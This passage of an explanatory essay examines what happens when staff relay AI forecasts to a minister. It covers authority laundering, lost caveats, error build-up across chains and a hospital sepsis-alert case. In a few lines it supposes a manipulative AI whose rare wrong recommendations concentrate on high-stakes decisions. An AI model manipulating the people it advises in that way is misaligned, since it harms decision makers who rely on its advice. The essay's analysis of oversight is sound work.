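Spiro also looked for signs that the models' errors had spread to people on Metaculus, a forecasting site, and found none distinguishable from chance. But the comparison ended only a few months after ChatGPT's launch and had about a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. The site's combined forecasts were also much more accurate than the models', so its users had little reason to copy the models.

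Finished papers make it hard to tell what has happened. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) points out that when two people agree, the record may not show whether they made the same mistake separately or one copied the other. It recommends logging each person's first judgement and when they saw other people's. A ministry could do the same with AI output by recording what each section thought before it consulted the model.

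Experiments suggest that readers won't make the correction themselves. In *The Illusion of Consensus*, Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019) gave 240 people invented news articles about Japan's economy. One group read four articles predicting growth, each citing a different expert, and one predicting the opposite. A second group read the same mix, but all four positive articles cited the same expert. A third read one article on each side. Compared with the third group, confidence in growth was 15 points higher with four experts and 13 points higher with one expert repeated four times. The difference between those two increases could easily be chance.

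Most participants had noticed the repetition. The pattern held even among those who correctly identified every source, and when the articles were essays by students with no expertise. It also seemed to hold for people who had just told the researchers that separate sources would be more believable, but the gap in that group was six points, and the group was too small to rule out a real difference.

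People did discount repetition when the articles were about a bear on a school campus. Four articles citing one witness raised confidence by only 4 points, compared with 23 when they cited separate witnesses. A forecast of an attack is more like a claim about the economy than one about a bear, because nobody can check it by looking. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, a newer experiment with 60 real-world claims, also found that whether a consensus was independent made no difference to most people, although some found an independent consensus more persuasive.

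The illusion shrinks if readers understand how the sources reached their conclusions. Researchers at the University of New South Wales found that participants trusted separate sources more than a repeated one when told that the separate sources had used different data and methods (*How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?*, 2022). They still gave the repeated source some extra credit. In all of these experiments, readers could find out that a source was the same, but a minister who receives papers from three sections may see three signatures and no mention that the same model contributed to each.

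Giving a repeated source some credit can be reasonable. If several journalists choose the same expert, she may be the best qualified. Similarly, if three sections each tested several models and picked this one for its record, their agreement is some evidence for the forecast, but it isn't if they all use the model because the ministry bought one licence.

### Taking the blame without having control

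A signature suggests that someone could have caught mistakes. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines accidents in which that wasn't true. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a "moral crumple zone", a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system.

One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water because they thought too much water was flowing. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the filters that clogged that night. Early headlines still attributed the accident to human error.

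An analyst with ten minutes to approve a forecast built from several hundred reports can sign or refuse, but has little chance of finding a mistake. The minister, seeing her name, may assume she had time to find one. Defenders of relays argue that accountability makes analysts careful, but it improves the advice only if they have the time and information to check the forecast.

Misplaced blame could also keep the AI's influence high after it fails. If the minister had used the model directly and closed the consulate for nothing, they would probably trust the model less next time. But if the analyst's name is on the paper, the department may treat the error as her misjudgement, replace her and keep using the model. The relay would then give the model lasting authority, because the model's failures would no longer reduce trust in it.

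This argument extends to advice only by inference from accidents with machinery, and Three Mile Island only partly supports it. The presidential commission emphasised the operators' mistakes, but it also described systemic problems, and the accident changed the course of the American nuclear industry, so blaming the operators didn't protect the technology for long. A wrong forecast about one port is less likely to bring a public inquiry, so the department's first explanation may stand.

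### Good reasons to endorse, and reasons to discount

People may pass on an AI's text unchanged because they are careless or because the text is good, so a low rate of editing does not prove laundering. If the model forecasts better than the analyst does, her changes could make the paper worse. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, writers who chose the AI's paragraph over their own said in just over half of cases that it reflected their opinion better.

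The analyst might also vouch for a forecast she can't check line by line, because she has scored the model's last hundred forecasts and knows how often it was right. The model's record is a sound reason for trust, but the minister can weigh it only if the analyst explains that a model made the forecast and how accurate it has been. This defence therefore doesn't cover an analyst who doesn't mention the model.

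Ministers may also discount papers from staff they know to use AI. Some experiments have found that people who disclose AI use are trusted less, and a field experiment at a bank has tested whether advice carries more weight when a human delivers it. If the minister's discount were as large as the authority the human adds, the relay would give the AI no extra influence on average.

A minister can discount papers for AI influence only if they know or suspect that staff are using AI. Röttger and colleagues' readers didn't know, and the researchers note that people generally struggle to tell AI text from human text without disclosure. A minister who discounts every paper will penalise the analyst who checked all the reports as much as the one who checked none. And if staff lose trust by admitting that they used a model, they have a reason not to mention it.

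## The case that relays mainly lose the caveats

A relay might change the minister's decision just by shortening the AI's advice, even if it neither checks the advice nor lends it authority. In the port example, the section head and the briefer both have to leave something out. They will probably cut the note about old reports first, because it takes a sentence to explain and the minister hasn't asked about it, while the 65 per cent chance of an attack answers the minister's question in a few words.

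On this view, adding relays makes things worse even if everyone is careful, because relays mainly shorten the advice and each one may cut more of the caveats. A second relay would help if relays mainly filtered the advice, since it would be another chance to catch a mistake.

### Passing on the conclusion without the evidence

*Organizations* (March and Simon, 1993), a classic of management theory first published in 1958, calls this process "uncertainty absorption". Someone draws an inference from a body of evidence, then passes on the inference instead of the evidence. The recipient can check it against what else they know but can't re-examine the evidence, so they mostly have to trust whoever drew the inference.

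In the port example, the model reduces several hundred reports to "65 per cent". The analyst writes that an attack is likely, the section head writes that the department expects one, and the briefer says that one is coming. Each statement differs only slightly from the one before it, but by the end the minister can't tell whether the warning rests on recent reports or old ones, or how sure anyone was.

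The model draws the first and largest inference here, and a minister who read its two pages directly still wouldn't have the evidence. But the human relays remove the list of reports, the note about their age, and the minister's chance to ask the model what the recent ones suggest.

March and Simon were describing how organisations normally work. As *Artificial Organisations* (2026) summarises their reasoning, nobody has enough attention or memory to process all the relevant information, so organisations divide problems up and send each part to someone who can handle it. A minister, for example, employs analysts to avoid having to read several hundred reports. Weick (2020), in *Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing*, quotes a similar idea from his 1969 book, that organisations turn ambiguous information into something definite enough to work with and of a kind they are used to. If he is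 right, doubts don't disappear at random, and what remains will tend to resemble what the organisation already believed.

Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues reviewed the book's influence and found that scholars still draw on its concepts, although it grew out of the industrial world of the 1950s. But we can't tell from the theory how much a message loses at each step, or whether doubts disappear sooner than facts.

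### A warning passed from person to person

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, measured the loss in 15 chains of about ten people. The study is evidence by analogy, since it involved no AI. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six media articles about triclosan, an antibacterial agent whose safety is disputed. The researchers then switched off the screen and brought in a second person, and the two discussed triclosan for as long as they liked. The second person then talked to a third, and so on.

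The researchers listed 61 pieces of information from the recordings, such as a particular side effect in mice, and followed each one down the chains. In one typical chain, the first person mentioned 30 pieces, the second passed on 13 of them, and only three reached the end, all distorted. People in this chain also added seven new pieces, two of which reached the end. Across all the chains, information was most likely to disappear at the first two positions. After that, each piece had about a one in five chance of disappearing at each step.

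The chains also diverged. On average, 53 per cent of the information in one chain was missing from another at the first position, and 87 per cent by the tenth. One chain ended up focusing on Greenpeace protests and another on breastfeeding. Two ministers who received the same forecast through different staff might likewise hear different reasons for it.

The tone changed too. The researchers marked each sentence as alarming, reassuring or neutral. Both alarming and reassuring sentences became rarer, but the reassuring ones disappeared faster. For the speaker at position n, the curves they fitted to the data are:

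share of reassuring sentences remaining = n^(−0.96)

share of alarming sentences remaining = n^(−0.62)

By the third speaker, about 35 per cent of the reassuring sentences and 51 per cent of the alarming ones remain. By the tenth, 11 and 24 per cent remain. If the first speaker had used equal numbers of each, alarming sentences would make up 59 per cent of the total by the third speaker and 69 per cent by the tenth.

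Speakers tended to push the message towards their own view, dropping more of the reassurance if they thought triclosan dangerous and more of the alarm if they were less worried. The correlation was weak (0.25), and the researchers measured speakers' views after the conversations, which could have shaped them. Listeners moved towards the tone of what they heard, by an amount equivalent to giving advice a weight of about 0.45. That figure is approximate because participants knew nothing about triclosan beforehand, so the researchers used their attitudes to chemicals in food and cosmetics as a starting point.

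Moussaïd and colleagues built a computer simulation from these results. When everyone in a simulated chain began with the same opinion, the message drifted towards that opinion, and eventually the original content had no effect on what people believed. If that happened in a ministry where everyone already expected trouble at the port, the minister would get a warning whatever the AI had forecast. The AI would have very little influence, even if everyone thought they were passing on its forecast.

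The experiment doesn't show that caveats are lost first. The researchers sorted information by topic, such as side effects or personal anecdotes, and found no significant difference in how fast the topics disappeared. They didn't count expressions of doubt separately. Their closest measure of lost caveats was the change in tone, because a reassuring sentence often works as a caveat on an alarming one.

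### Text passed between language models

*Lost Before Translation* (Ghafouri and Ferrara, 2026) did count expressions of doubt, but its relays were language models. It is therefore a poor guide to what an analyst would do unaided, but a better one to what happens if the section head asks a model to cut her paper to a page.

Each chain had 100 steps. At each step, a fresh copy of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash received a text and an instruction to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A final step rewrote the result for a human reader. The researchers ran 100 chains for each starting text.

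One text was a made-up news article of 195 words about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers tracked 26 details, and an average of 8.8 survived in a text that had shrunk to about 50 words. The name of the city always survived, and the cost usually did. Quotations, percentages and hedges disappeared fastest. A single rewrite removed about half of the hedges, but the article contained only two: a councilman's warning that the budget was "likely to increase" and the mayor's acknowledgement of concerns about competing priorities.

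In a second test, the models made tentative text more confident but also toned down overconfident text. The researchers wrote ten versions of a short text about artificial sweeteners, with the same facts but wording that ranged from very tentative to absolutely certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of certainty, and after 100 steps they had all settled at around 4.4.

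If a weak forecast and a strong one both reach the minister in the same moderately confident tone, the minister can't tell which deserves more weight. This problem is different from inflated confidence because it can occur even when the department is neither too confident nor too cautious on average.

Disagreement faded as well. A text on data privacy began with three points of view, and on average fewer than one was still recognisable at the end. The researchers looked for keywords, so they may have missed some views that the models had reworded. In another test, where texts contained four arguments about a policy, the more persuasive arguments kept 25 per cent of their content and the less persuasive ones 14 per cent. That gap mostly disappeared when each argument was passed on alone, which suggests that the weaker arguments lost more because they were competing for space. A colleague's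 dissent in a one-page paper faces similar competition.

In each follow-up survey, about 200 people read either an original text or one that had been through the chain. Readers of the original library article answered 81 per cent of factual questions correctly, compared with 42 per cent for readers of the shortened version. Of the shortened version's readers, 78 per cent knew the cost, but only 1 per cent could identify the councilman who had opposed the plan. They noticed that something was missing and rated the article less informative.

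Readers trusted the sweetener texts more after they had passed through the chain. On a seven-point scale, trust in the tentative text rose from 3.56 to 4.30, and trust in the assertive one from 3.19 to 4.36. Lost hedges can't explain the second increase, because the chain had made that text less certain. Readers may prefer a moderate tone. The original texts were also odd enough to make readers wary, with phrases such as "biological certainty" in the assertive one and "might be considered by some" in the tentative one. An analyst's paper would rarely sound like either, so it would probably gain less trust from passing through a chain.

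### Short chains, professional staff and fixed forms

The port forecast passes through three people, far fewer than the ten or hundred steps in the experiments, but both experiments found that the largest losses came early. The second speaker in the typical triclosan chain dropped more than half of what the first had said, and the models removed about half of the hedges in one rewrite. A short chain therefore may not protect the note about old reports, though it might do more to preserve differences in tone. Ghafouri and Ferrara scored certainty only at every tenth step, so their results don't show how similar the texts had become after three. Studies of press releases and AI summaries, which usually involve a single rewrite, are a better guide to short chains.

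Professional relays should also lose less than the people in the triclosan experiment, who spoke from memory about a subject new to them and were paid a flat 15 euros. An analyst has the document in front of her, knows the port, and will have to defend what she writes. The briefer is more like the participants because he also answers from memory, and he has only five minutes, while they could talk for as long as they wanted.

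Expertise may not prevent a shift in tone. An analyst who has warned about the port for years has a stronger opinion about it than anyone in the experiment had about triclosan, and more ways to justify leaving out whatever doesn't fit it.

Fixed wording could help more. The models were told to share the important parts, which left them to decide whether a hedge was important. Ghafouri and Ferrara acknowledge that other instructions might produce different results. For people, the UK has a fixed scale of verbal terms. If the analyst chooses "likely" from it, the section head can't change it to "expects" without departing from the standard wording.

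A term from the scale shows the minister how much doubt there is but not the reason for it. The word "likely" would reach the minister without the age of the reports. The department could add a compulsory line giving the date of the most recent source, which a busy section head would have to delete on purpose. But if the line appeared on every paper, readers might stop noticing it, as they might with a standard footer about AI assistance. Weick cites the sociologist Diane Vaughan's finding that anomalies in the space shuttle's performance had come to seem routine before the Challenger disaster.

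Talking to the minister might preserve doubts that look awkward on paper, because the minister can ask how sure the department is. Daft and Lengel (1986) report earlier research in which people in organisations preferred to discuss ambiguous matters face to face and used writing for clear ones. But the triclosan participants also talked face to face, with no time limit, and still lost most of the information. The minister's question helps only if the briefer knows the answer, and he won't if the section head has already cut the note.

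A department can also build doubt into what it recommends. Weick describes how wildland firefighters post lookouts and stay in contact based on what they know about a fire, but also prepare escape routes and safety zones in case they are wrong. Similarly, the analyst could recommend sending some staff home for two weeks instead of closing the consulate. If the note about old reports then disappeared, the minister would still be choosing an easily reversed step.

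### Whether missing caveats make the minister more likely to act

A caveat usually gives the reader a reason to hesitate, so removing it should make them more willing to act. A common complaint about the intelligence on Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war is that lost caveats had this effect. Similarly, in the port example, a minister who knew how old the reports were might have kept the consulate open.

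Some caveats, such as details of method and source, can make a claim more convincing. If three of the reports came from an agent with an excellent record, cutting the list of sources would remove a good reason to believe the forecast. A relay who drops the list of sources and the note about their age might therefore make the minister either more or less willing to act.

Whether relays increase or reduce the AI's influence also depends on what it has advised. People in the triclosan chains favoured alarming statements over reassuring ones. If ministry staff did the same, they would strengthen the model's forecasts of an attack but weaken its forecasts that nothing will happen.

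Language models may have the opposite effect. In another of Ghafouri and Ferrara's tests, an anxious post about changing jobs still read as anxious in 96 per cent of runs after 100 steps. When the last step rewrote it for a human reader, this fell to 27 per cent, and in 55 per cent of runs the post read as hopeful. The result may not carry over to a warning of an attack, but a section head who has asked a model to make such a warning suitable for the minister should check that it still reads as a warning.

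The same surveys found little sign that the missing material changed what readers wanted to do. People who read the shortened library article were not significantly more supportive of the project, although the article had lost most of the main objection to it. Readers trusted the processed sweetener texts more, but were no more willing to use sweeteners. People who read the processed text about whether a university should host a controversial speaker supported the event about as much as those who read the original, and were less confident in their position. These were small surveys about hypothetical choices, and could have missed modest effects. Still, they count against the assumption that advice becomes more influential whenever it loses its caveats.

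Missing caveats can change decisions even when they don't bias the minister's beliefs. Suppose the department sends the minister many forecasts of a 65 per cent chance of attack. Half are based on recent reports, and an attack follows 80 per cent of those forecasts. The other half are based on old reports, and an attack follows 50 per cent. Without a note about the reports' age, the minister can only treat every forecast as a 65 per cent chance, which is correct on average.

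Without the note, a minister who closes a consulate whenever the risk is above 60 per cent would act on every forecast. With it, they would act only on the half with recent reports. A minister who waits for a risk above 70 per cent would never act without the note, and would act on half of the forecasts with it. When the note is lost, the first minister therefore closes consulates that should have stayed open by their own standard, and the second keeps open consulates that should have closed by theirs.

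Both of these ministers know how often the department's forecasts come true. A minister who didn't know this, and took "the department expects an attack" to mean an attack was almost certain, would close the consulate every time.

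## What the three views disagree about, in numbers

A relay can stop some of an AI's wrong advice and still make the minister more willing to act on the rest. Whether the relay does more good than harm depends on the size of each effect.

### When a relay breaks even

Consider only the AI's wrong recommendations, such as a warning of an attack that never comes. Let d be the probability that the minister acts on one after reading it directly. With a relay, the minister acts only if the relay passes the warning on (probability p) and the minister then accepts it (probability r). The relay reduces the harm only if:

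p × r < d

Suppose the minister would close the consulate after 30 per cent of false alarms read directly, but after 45 per cent of those that arrive in the analyst's paper. The analyst then reduces the harm only if p, the share of false alarms she passes on, is below 0.30/0.45, or two-thirds, so she has to stop more than a third of them. If she stops a quarter, the minister acts on 34 per cent of all false alarms, which is worse than having no analyst. If she stops more than 70 per cent, she reduces the harm however much the minister trusts her, because the minister can't act on more false alarms than she passes on.

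To see the downside of blocking, suppose that 80 of the AI's 100 recommendations are right. The minister would act on 50 per cent of the right ones after reading them directly, and on 75 per cent if they came through the analyst. For the wrong ones, the rates are still 30 and 45 per cent.

| Arrangement | Right advice acted on | Wrong advice acted on |
|---|---|---|
| Minister reads the AI directly | 40 | 6 |
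| Analyst passes on everything | 60 | 9 |
| Analyst stops 40 per cent of everything | 36 | 5.4 |
| Analyst stops half of the wrong advice and a tenth of the right | 54 | 4.5 |

Compared with the direct channel, the analyst who blocks 40 per cent of everything prevents 0.6 mistakes and loses four good decisions. That is worthwhile only if a mistake does at least 6.7 times as much harm as a good decision does good. But at that ratio the AI's advice does as much harm as good even when the minister reads it directly, so the minister might as well ignore the AI. Blocking is therefore useful only if the analyst blocks a larger share of the bad advice than of the good.

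The analyst who passes on everything unchecked adds 20 good decisions and three mistakes, so laundering a mostly accurate AI's advice can improve decisions on average. Laundering is more dangerous if the AI is manipulative, because its few wrong recommendations could be the ones with the most at stake.

The calculation assumes that blocked advice has no effect, which may be untrue. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) compared clinicians who saw an AI's inaccurate predictions with clinicians who were told that the AI had withheld them. Withholding reduced the harm overall but increased false negatives, where a clinician misses a condition the patient has. A minister who hears nothing about the port may similarly assume that all is well.

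### What a lost caveat adds

Suppose the analyst's paper drops the AI's caveats, raising the uptake of wrong advice from 0.45 to 0.60. She now has to stop more than half of the false alarms to break even. If she still stops only 40 per cent, the share of all false alarms that the minister acts on rises from 27 to 36 per cent, which is enough to change her net effect from reducing the harm to increasing it.

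An increase that large is unlikely if the only caveats lost are expressions of doubt, because wrong advice often contains none. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3 per cent of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. If the same share of the wrong port forecasts had no hedge, r could reach 0.60 only if the minister had never acted on a hedged false alarm. If the minister had acted on 30 per cent of hedged false alarms and 50 per cent of unhedged ones, removing every hedge would raise r from 0.45 to 0.50, and the analyst would need to stop 40 per cent. Losing the dates of the reports or the list of sources could raise r further.

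Removing hedges also makes decision makers follow more of the right advice. The models in that study hedged 11.1 per cent of their right answers and 24.7 per cent of their wrong ones. At those rates, a model that gave 80 right recommendations and 20 wrong ones would hedge about nine of the right ones and five of the wrong ones. A minister who ignored every hedged recommendation would therefore ignore more right advice than wrong advice.

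The effect of a caveat on whether people rely on an answer seems to depend on its form. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4 per cent of the time, and on those beginning "I'm sure it's" 88 per cent. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), 192 people answered hard medical questions with help from a language model. Highlighting the model's most uncertain words, by contrast, made people agree with it more. Showing a score for the whole answer or for each step of its reasoning did not increase agreement, but made people less confident in their own answers.

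A useful caveat lowers trust more when the advice is wrong than when it is right. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), people read messages about where a partner had placed a puzzle piece and rated how likely the placement was to be correct. Their average rating was 67.3 out of 100 for detailed messages and 56.1 for hedged ones. They rated correct placements 16.8 points higher than wrong ones with the detailed messages, and 27.7 points higher with the hedged ones. In an exploratory "self-hedged" version, the messages sounded just as unsure, but the gap was only 8.8 points, which suggests that the doubt was often in the wrong places.

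### What rewriting can't add

An analyst who works only from the AI's two pages can't make up for lost detail by writing well. The data processing inequality, a result from information theory, implies that her paper can't contain more information about whether an attack is coming than those pages did.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply the inequality to language models that pass messages to one another. Let Y be the true answer, C the full text, and M a message that someone writes from it. Then:

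I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Here I(Y; C) is how much the full text reduces uncertainty about the answer, and I(Y; M) is how much the message does. Suppose the minister has a good rule for deciding from the briefer's three points. Given the two pages instead, the minister could pick out the same three points and apply the same rule, so having the two pages can't force a worse decision.

This comparison assumes ideal readers, but ministers are short of time. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) proves a similar result and concludes that hierarchies are needed only because of constraints such as how much one reader can take in. Tran and Kiela also accept that a reader who struggles with a long text may do better with a good summary.

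Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured this trade-off in a language model reconciling a ledger. The model made more mistakes as its text grew longer, but handing over to a fresh copy through a summary lost information. They predicted that handing over every five transactions would start to improve results once a ledger reached about ten transactions, and it did better than working without handovers at all three lengths they tested (20, 50 and 100). By analogy, a minister may gain more from a summary of several hundred reports than from a summary of two pages.

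The inequality also assumes a reader who can't be manipulated. An analyst who deletes flattery adds no information about the port, but could still improve a real minister's decision.

It also doesn't apply to an analyst who knows something that isn't in the two pages. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) divides the risk of a wrong decision into the lowest risk achievable with the available information and the extra risk from using that information badly. Checking the AI's assessment for contradictions can reduce only the extra risk, but opening a newer report or remembering that the navy holds an exercise every spring can lower the minimum.

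Equally short summaries can also differ in how well they direct further checking. In an example from Ao and colleagues, a service centre is one appointment slot short. A specialist can report whether a particular outside provider is free, or whether any provider is free. A yes to the first may solve the problem immediately, while a yes to the second shows which record to open. Similarly, a briefer with one sentence left could repeat that an attack is likely, or say that the newest reports are worth checking before the minister decides.

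### Errors that build up along the chain

Jackson, Malladi and McAdams (2026), in *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages*, calculate how quickly a yes-or-no message degrades. If each step reverses it with probability m, the chance that it is correct after T steps is:

(1 + (1 − 2m)^T) / 2

With m = 0.1 and three steps, this is (1 + 0.512)/2, or about 76 per cent. The chance of no reversal at all is 73 per cent, and the rest comes from two reversals cancelling out. So if the analyst, the section head and the briefer each reversed one forecast in ten, the minister would hear the AI's original forecast about 76 per cent of the time. If the AI were right 80 per cent of the time, the forecast the minister heard would be right about 65 per cent of the time.

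A one-in-ten chance of changing the message at each step is probably too high for professionals with a document in front of them. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2020) cites a similar rate for an online meme, which changed in about 11 per cent of reposts, and also describes a tweet about a fashion "shooting" in London that turned into a warning to stay safe. With a 2 per cent chance of change at each step (m = 0.02), the message would survive three steps 94 per cent of the time.

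Reversals may also be more common in one direction. Suppose each relay turns "no attack" into "attack" 15 per cent of the time, and "attack" into "no attack" 5 per cent of the time. After three relays, the minister hears the AI's forecasts of an attack correctly 88 per cent of the time, but its forecasts of no attack only 63 per cent of the time.

A minister who knew these rates could correct for them by consulting enough independent sources. Without knowing them, the minister can't tell whether a run of warnings reflects the danger or the staff's tendency to raise the alarm. After three steps the minister can still learn something, since warnings arrive 88 per cent of the time when the AI forecasts an attack and 37 per cent when it doesn't. As the chain gets longer, the share of messages warning of an attack approaches 75 per cent whatever the AI forecast. The 2026 paper proves that even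 slight uncertainty about the staff's bias makes it impossible to learn anything from a long enough chain, however many sources there are. The 2020 paper recommends limiting how many times people pass a message on.

These formulas assume that a relay is no better at spotting wrong messages than right ones. An analyst who knows the port should do better, but she may gain less than she expects. Suppose the AI is right 80 per cent of the time, and she corrects half of its wrong forecasts but reverses a tenth of its right ones. Her version is right 82 per cent of the time:

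0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

This AI is right 80 per cent of the time, so the analyst improves accuracy only if she corrects wrong forecasts at more than four times the rate at which she spoils right ones. If the AI were right 95 per cent of the time, the ratio would have to be more than 19 to one. As models improve, analysts therefore have to be more selective in their edits to improve accuracy.

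### Relays with aims of their own

An analyst might also want a particular outcome, such as keeping the consulate open. *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022) models a chain in which each person can hide information but can't add any, and everyone knows what the people before them choose to hide. If two people in the chain have strongly opposed preferences, no information reaches the top. When the decision is between two actions, the last person before the decision maker can be especially important, because everyone lower down must send something that person will pass on. A minister who can choose only one relay should therefore choose the briefer.

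In *Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013), people in the chain can lie. Adding relays can't improve the information if everyone follows a fixed strategy, but it may if they randomise. *The Design and Price of Influence* (2024) shows that removing an intermediary can leave the decision maker worse off, because a self-interested source can then present whatever evidence suits it. A relay with different aims might therefore restrain a manipulative AI, even if the relay isn't neutral.

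The minister may also ask a chatbot for a second opinion. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) models an adviser who can predict what the AI will recommend but not whether the decision maker will consult it. The adviser isn't a relay, because the AI reaches the decision maker directly, but the paper shows how a relay might behave if the minister could also see the AI's original output.

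In one experiment, 69 participants made forecasts with advice from two sources, labelled a workplace AI and a personal AI. On average, they gave their own first forecast a weight of 0.35, the workplace AI 0.37 and the personal AI 0.28. Suppose a minister gives the same weights to their own view, an analyst and a chatbot, respectively. The minister initially puts the chance of an attack at 40 per cent, the chatbot will say 65 per cent, and the analyst wants the minister to end up at 45 per cent. If the analyst knows the minister will ask the chatbot, she should report about 35 per cent; if she knows they won't, about 50 per cent. If the minister is equally likely to ask or not, her best report is about 45 per cent, which leaves the minister at 49 per cent if they ask and 42 per cent if they don't.

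The analyst may write 35 per cent in good faith because she believes 45 per cent is correct, but anyone who later reads her figure will misjudge what she believed. A department that gives ministers the AI's original output as a check should therefore expect some analysts to change what they write.

Ministers may not look at the original even when they can. In some rounds of the experiment, participants could see the personal AI's advice only by typing a code. They got the advice in 51 per cent of rounds when they had ten seconds to enter four characters, and in 20 per cent when they had eight seconds to enter ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never got it in these rounds. The order of the rounds was fixed, so fatigue may explain some of the decline, but the result suggests that offering fuller detail on request protects few people if requesting it takes effort.

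### The cruxes

The case for relays as a safeguard depends on whether they stop wrong advice more often than right advice. Testing this requires separate pass rates for right and wrong recommendations, in cases where the correct answer eventually becomes known. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a definition of appropriate reliance as telling correct AI advice from incorrect advice and acting on the difference. With a relay, the analyst does the first and the minister does the second, so a study has to follow both.

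The laundering view depends on people giving the same advice more weight when a human delivers it. Liu and Sinchaisri found no consistent preference for human advice. On one measure, participants with only one adviser gave a weight of 0.55 to a human expert, 0.55 to the personal AI and 0.65 to the workplace AI, with wide margins of error. On another, the human expert was slightly ahead, at 0.44 against 0.41 for the personal AI and 0.38 for the workplace AI. The experiment presented the expert's advice as the expert's own, so it doesn't show what happens when a person passes on an AI's advice.

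The third view depends on whether doubts and sources reach the decision maker, and whether they would change the decision if they did. A study that only counts missing caveats can't show that relays make decisions worse, because the decision maker might have ignored them anyway.

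## Do relays stop wrong advice? Evidence from hospital alerts

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that can lead to organ failure or death if doctors treat it too late. Many American hospitals use software to estimate which patients are developing it. In some, the software's warning goes first to a nurse, who decides whether and how to tell a doctor.

These hospitals provide direct evidence about relays. A patient may get unnecessary antibiotics if the nurse passes on a false alarm, and a patient with sepsis may wait longer for antibiotics if she holds back a correct warning.

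### From a red card to a phone call

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina adopted a relay after direct alerts had failed. *The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier warning system whose pop-ups appeared more than 100 times a day for some high-risk patients. Staff cancelled 86 per cent of them. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) explains that the team behind the replacement, Sepsis Watch, therefore decided to send warnings to rapid response nurses, a mobile team that cares for patients throughout the hospital.

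Sepsis Watch went live in November 2018. Every hour, a model uses each patient's medical history, vital signs, test results and medication to estimate how likely they are to meet Duke's criteria for sepsis within the next four hours. A separate program checks every five minutes for patients who already meet the criteria. The nurse's tablet shows a coloured card for each patient in the emergency department. Black means the patient meets the criteria, red means a risk score above 60 per cent, and orange and yellow mean lower risks.

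The nurse phones the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patient, about each black or red card. If the physician decides against treating for sepsis, the nurse moves the card to a list of screened patients. If the physician decides to treat, the nurse moves the card to a treatment list and writes a note for the doctor who will take over once the patient is admitted. The nurse then tracks whether staff complete the recommended tests and treatments, which are due after three and six hours, and follows up if they fall behind.

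The nurses couldn't diagnose sepsis or order treatment. At first they were instructed to call about every black or red card, so they weren't meant to filter out wrong warnings. Only about 20 per cent of patients with a red card went on to develop sepsis, so a nurse who followed the instructions would make about four unnecessary calls for each useful one.

Other hospitals have similar rules. Northern Light Health's *Possible Adult Sepsis Alerts* (2025) gives nurses two steps when an alert arrives: notify the provider and document having done so. Those alerts come from fixed criteria rather than a learning model, but a nurse following the same steps for an AI's warnings would forward them without filtering.

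### Checking the patient but not the model

Duke's nurses soon began opening the patient's full record before phoning to pass on a warning, although the designers hadn't asked them to. Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians in early 2019 about how this worked. Four of the fifteen had helped to develop Sepsis Watch, so the group may have viewed it more favourably than their colleagues did.

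The nurses felt uncomfortable assessing patients whose records contained little information, so they often waited for more before phoning. Waiting can filter out false alarms, since an abnormal reading may return to normal, but it also uses up the time an early warning is supposed to gain. At Duke, sepsis began about two hours after admission on average, so a delay of even an hour could remove much of the benefit. The model also updated its estimate every hour, so it would have used most of the new information without a nurse's help.

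When nurses did phone physicians, they mentioned details from the record, such as a patient's cough or a test the physician had already ordered. One said this was to show that it wasn't "a cold call". Physicians are partly right to trust a warning more when the nurse has read the record, because reading it gives her a chance to notice reasons to doubt the warning. But a nurse who looked up one detail to make the call go smoothly would sound much like one who had weighed all the evidence.

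The nurses trusted the model more than the physicians did. The nurses thought it was more accurate than the scoring system they had used before, and the project team had given them data on the model's successes. The physicians said it missed some serious cases and raised false alarms about other conditions, such as flare-ups of chronic lung disease. Several asked to hear about cases they had missed and the model had caught. The two groups may have disagreed because they had seen different evidence, so we can't tell from their disagreement which group was closer to the truth.

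One physician complained that a call from Sepsis Watch came about an hour after every order for blood cultures, a test for infection. The model's inputs include tests and drugs that doctors order when they suspect sepsis, so a call may repeat the physician's own suspicion as though it were a separate warning. This physician had noticed the pattern and discounted the calls, but one who hadn't noticed it would count the same evidence twice. Similarly, three sections of a ministry might seem to agree because they had all copied one model.

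Neither nurses nor physicians felt they knew enough to judge whether the model was valid. Physicians sometimes asked the nurses why a patient was at high risk, but Sepsis Watch gives no reasons for its scores. Some staff made up their own explanations, according to *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It*. One nurse wrongly believed that the system searched records for keywords. A doctor told colleagues to trust it because it was probably smarter than they were. Beliefs like these make it harder to screen warnings, because someone who is wrong about how a model works will probably also be wrong about when it fails. Sendak's team changed its training after hearing from staff.

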